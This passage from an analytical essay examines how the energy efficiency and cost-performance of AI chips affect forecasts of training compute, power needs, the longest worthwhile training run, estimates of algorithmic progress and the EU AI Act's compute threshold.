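Some of the assumptions make the limit look higher than it may be in practice. For the shortest wires, Ho and colleagues considered only those inside the arithmetic unit, but a real chip also has to fetch data. By their figures, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules today, about thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation. The assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits may instead make the limit look too low. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit limit would be four times higher, which would allow four more years of improvement at 40% a year.

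The limit also applies only to the current type of chip, which is digital, represents data with electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and loses the energy of each switching operation as heat. The estimate excludes optical links, computing inside memory and reversible circuits, which recover part of the switching energy. Any of these could raise the limit, but reversible circuits in particular would require engineers to redesign chips substantially.

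Efficiency gains could slow long before they reach a physical limit, as they have in the past. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, which means annual growth fell from 59% to 29%. Coroamă and colleagues expect present trends to continue for the next few years. They reviewed the literature, interviewed four experts and found room for improvement in all the main sources of efficiency up to 2030, but considered later years too uncertain to project.

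Smaller circuits are the most doubtful source of further efficiency gains. Coroamă and colleagues identify them as the main cause of past gains, but the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. If the roadmap is right, chip designers will have to find most of a 40% yearly gain elsewhere. Shorter number formats are an obvious candidate, but a trend measured in 16-bit arithmetic doesn't include the gains from them.

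## What the two rates imply for forecasts of AI computing power

Forecasters want to know how much computation developers will be able to put into a single AI model in a few years. Training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, is the product of four factors:

training compute = hardware spending × performance per dollar × running time × share of peak speed reached

The case for continued rapid growth rests on these premises:

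1. Performance per dollar keeps rising at its past rate.
2. Developers keep spending more on hardware and find the electricity to run it.
3. Training runs keep getting longer.
4. Chips keep reaching about the same share of their peak speed.

If all four hold, training compute will keep growing about as fast as it has so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

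The formula is true by definition only if every quantity in it uses the same number format. Rahman's 30% compares chips in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally when measuring training compute. So when developers switch to shorter formats, training compute rises more than the formula predicts. The effect has been modest so far. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.0-fold in the fastest format available, a difference of about 11% a year.

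### How much of the growth comes from better hardware

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. For a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, the share is ln(1.3) / ln(5) = 0.262 / 1.609, or 16%. At 49%, the rate Epoch AI measured for the average dollar spent since 2023, the share is 25%. Epoch estimates that longer training runs contribute another factor of 1.4 a year, and hardware spending has to supply most of the rest.

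| Source of growth | If performance per dollar rises 30% | If it rises 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.30-fold a year (16%) | 1.49-fold a year (25%) |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold (21%) | 1.4-fold (21%) |
| Remainder, mostly hardware spending | 2.7-fold (63%) | 2.4-fold (54%) |
| Training compute | 5-fold (100%) | 5-fold (100%) |

Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year allows a rough check on the two rates in the table. Epoch charges each run for the share of the hardware's life it uses, so the estimate includes the effect of longer runs. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 3.5-fold growth in cost implies that performance per dollar grows 1.43-fold a year, which is between the two rates. Rounding alone could move that result almost as far as either rate, so the check doesn't settle which is right.

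Pilz and colleagues' data imply that performance per dollar rose 32% a year, which is closer to the lower rate. The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The 32% figure is only partly independent of Rahman's 30%, because Pilz and colleagues used Epoch's chip data to estimate many of the costs.

Better hardware matters much more to a developer whose budget is fixed. Four years of progress would give such a developer 2.9 times as much compute at 30% a year, or 4.9 times as much at 49%. Over the same four years, compute at the frontier would grow 625-fold if the current trend continued. At either rate, a university group that spends the same amount every year falls further behind the frontier.

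An error in the hardware rate has surprisingly little effect on forecasts of frontier training compute. If performance per dollar stopped improving now and all other trends continued, training compute would grow 127- to 219-fold in four years instead of 625-fold. That is the level the trend would have reached 8 to 12 months earlier. The objection that hardware progress comes in spurts and that some past gains can't be repeated is therefore fairly weak against the forecast, even though it is strong against the rate. It would become stronger if budgets stopped growing, because hardware would then have to supply more of the growth in compute.

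The share of peak speed that training reaches matters even less. Pilz and colleagues assume it is 40% on average. Raising it to 100%, which nobody expects, would be a one-time gain of 2.5 times as much compute, equal to less than seven months of growth at the current pace.

### Whether spending can keep growing

The forecast depends mostly on the assumption about spending. At the rates in the table, the value of the hardware used for the largest training runs would have to grow 33- to 57-fold in four years.

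Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to doubt that AI computing power will keep growing at its current pace. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a large data center takes one to three years. At around $300 billion, chip makers would need new factories, which take four or five years to build. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its product. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money would have to wait longer at each step. If OpenAI's stock of computing hardware kept growing 2.2-fold a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with the added delays it would arrive around 2035.

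Spending on compute has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Developers can also delay a slowdown in the growth of training compute by using a larger share of their existing chips for training. Epoch thought this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two.

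After allowing for longer runs, the total speed of the hardware behind the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year, but the total speed of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest runs are therefore taking up a growing share of the world's chips. That share can't keep rising indefinitely, but there is still room for it to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025.

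Borrowing is also becoming more important. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In August, after a case study of Anthropic, Epoch still considered financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an earlier and broader assessment, concluded that investment, chips and power could all keep growing until 2030. However, it listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and that risk matters more as lenders supply a larger share of the money.

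### Power and the extrapolation to 2030

The same method works for electricity:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in running time)

Pilz and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for the compute of the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024. Dividing this by 1.4 for efficiency and by another 1.4 for longer runs gives 2.1-fold yearly growth in power, close to the yearly doubling they observed in leading AI supercomputers. Without efficiency gains, power would have had to triple every year, an 81-fold increase over four years instead of 21-fold.

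This agreement is weaker evidence for the 40% figure than it seems, because other combinations of factors give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes the yearly doubling to a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency over ten years, an eightfold gain from shorter number formats and a fourfold increase in running time. A 12-fold improvement over ten years is only 28% a year. Epoch probably counts the gain from tensor cores under number formats here, while Rahman's 40% includes it.

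Newer data fit the 40% figure better. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024. Those are yearly increases of 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency rose about 43% a year. Both doubling times are rounded, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

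Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to June 2030, starting from Colossus:

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Yearly growth | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6-fold | 2 million |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $7 billion | 1.9-fold | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0-fold | 9 gigawatts |
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10²² |

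They thought developers could get the chips and the money. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. The buildings would add about $90 billion to the cost, but companies were already announcing projects on this scale, such as OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate data centers over four years. They expected power to be the first constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site needed even several gigawatts. They expected developers to respond by spreading training runs across several sites.

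The largest data centers have so far grown faster than the extrapolation, which put the leading system at the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in mid-2026 and a million in mid-2027. By November 2026, Epoch estimated that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because Epoch may convert chips to H100s using a different number format. The largest sites were also approaching one gigawatt, roughly the level that Pilz and colleagues expected in 2027. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass nine gigawatts in 2029.

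In December 2025, Epoch argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Events since then support this at the scale of one gigawatt but provide little evidence about nine gigawatts. Epoch has also outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first.

### The longest worthwhile training run

The rate of hardware progress also limits how long a training run should last. A developer who buys chips early can use them for longer, while one who waits gets better chips for the same money. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model of this trade-off.

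Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time *D*. Performance per dollar grows exponentially at the continuous rate *g* = ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is the yearly growth rate. If the developer buys the chips and starts training at time *s*, the compute per dollar is

*F*(*s*) = *H*₀ × e^(*gs*) × (*D* − *s*)

where *H*₀ is performance per dollar at time zero. The derivative with respect to *s* is *H*₀ × e^(*gs*) × [*g*(*D* − *s*) − 1]. It equals zero when *D* − *s* = 1/*g*, so the best length for the run is 1 / ln(1 + *r*). At 30% a year that is 3.8 years, and at 49% it is 2.5 years.

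A developer loses little compute by missing the best run length by a year or two. At 30% a year, a two-year run achieves 84% of the maximum compute and a six-year run achieves 89%.

Improvements in training methods greatly shorten the limit on the length of a training run. A developer usually has to choose a method at the start of a run, so waiting gives access to better algorithms as well as better chips, and the two continuous rates of improvement add together. Epoch's updated model assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that performance per dollar rises 35% a year. The limit is then 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

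| Yearly rise in performance per dollar | Limit with hardware progress alone | Limit when algorithms also improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 years | 8.8 months |
| 35% | 3.3 years | 8.6 months |
| 43% | 2.8 years | 8.2 months |
| 49% | 2.5 years | 8.0 months |

Once the model includes algorithms, the choice of hardware rate changes the limit by less than a month. Uncertainty about algorithms has a much larger effect and is the main reason Epoch's 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

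Growing budgets would also shorten the limit if developers had to buy all their chips at the start, because those who waited would have more money to spend. But developers can add chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines growing budgets, better algorithms and chips added during the run. The limit in that case is 10.2 months, using their older growth rates.

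Developers don't appear to have weighed this trade-off in past training runs. Across 95 runs up to 2023, the chips were on average about two and a half years old. If developers had been giving up better hardware for more training time, longer runs would have used less cost-effective chips, but they did not. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so starting slightly later would not have brought better hardware for most runs. The model also does not account for the chips' usefulness after the run.

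This is good evidence against the model as a description of how developers make decisions. It is weaker evidence against the model as an upper limit on training time, because developers who want to release early, or who can rent or reuse chips, have reason to train for less time than the limit. The longest of the 95 runs took six months.

If the limit holds, longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch estimates that runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers added chips faster.

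### Separating algorithms from hardware in AI prices

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used historical prices for language models, and the amount of text each model read and wrote on standard tests, to estimate how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell. The price fell about fivefold to tenfold a year among models that beat all earlier ones on either score or price.

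To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they divided the price decline by the improvement in hardware. They used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between hosts should keep profit margins low. Prices fell 4.60-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 4.68-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

For hardware, Gundlach and colleagues cited Rahman's note but read the 30% as a fall in cost, as Stanford HAI did. They therefore divided by 1.43 instead of 1.30. The choice changes the result as follows:

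| Assumed hardware improvement | Algorithmic progress, science questions | Algorithmic progress, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30-fold a year (Rahman's figure) | 3.54-fold | 3.60-fold |
| 1.43-fold (the rate they used) | 3.22-fold | 3.28-fold |
| 1.49-fold (Epoch's sales-weighted estimate) | 3.09-fold | 3.14-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion of roughly threefold progress a year holds despite the misreading, because the 90% interval for the science questions, 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, is far wider than the differences between rows. The choice of models also matters more than the choice of row. When all open-weight models are included, not only those that improved on score or price, the price for a given science score fell just 1.21-fold a year. Dividing that by any of the three hardware rates would imply that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues plausibly suggest that many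 developers were optimizing for speed or other abilities instead, but this means the threefold figure describes the best models for the price, not the whole field.

The method also assumes that hosts pass on hardware improvements at the rate of the long-term trend. Chip rental prices don't always follow that trend, so over a short period some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from changes in those prices.

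### The EU AI Act's compute threshold

A fixed threshold for training compute gets cheaper to reach every year. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such models count as posing systemic risk, and their developers have additional obligations.

HAI puts the H100 at 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip runs for four years (126 million seconds) at 40% of its peak speed, each dollar buys 22 × 10⁹ × 1.26 × 10⁸ × 0.4 = 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the hardware for 10²⁵ operations costs about $9 million. Five years later, it would cost $2.4 million if performance per dollar rises 30% a year, or $1.5 million if cost falls 30% a year.

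The starting figure is realistic. Epoch estimates that Inflection-2, which used almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, cost about $10 million to train, and that Mistral Large cost about the same with slightly more compute. GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Inflection-2 and cost about $40 million, but it came out earlier.

Few developers could complete the run with only $9 million, however, because that sum covers only a small part of the chips' working life. Finishing in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s, which would cost almost $150 million to buy at HAI's implied price or about $17 million to rent at $2.40 an hour. Staff and experiments would add to that cost. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

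Even so, the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above it by June 2025, and Grok 4, released the following month, used 50 times the threshold amount of compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Raising it tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, would help only for a while. Epoch AI projects from past trends that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

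The law, in the wording reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" as one of the reasons. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. If the aim were to keep the cost of reaching the threshold constant, hardware progress alone would justify raising it 3.7-fold over five years at Rahman's rate. Keeping pace with the largest training runs would mean raising it fivefold every year. However, models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP become more capable each year as algorithms improve, so a regulator concerned with absolute capabilities might have reason to lower the threshold instead.
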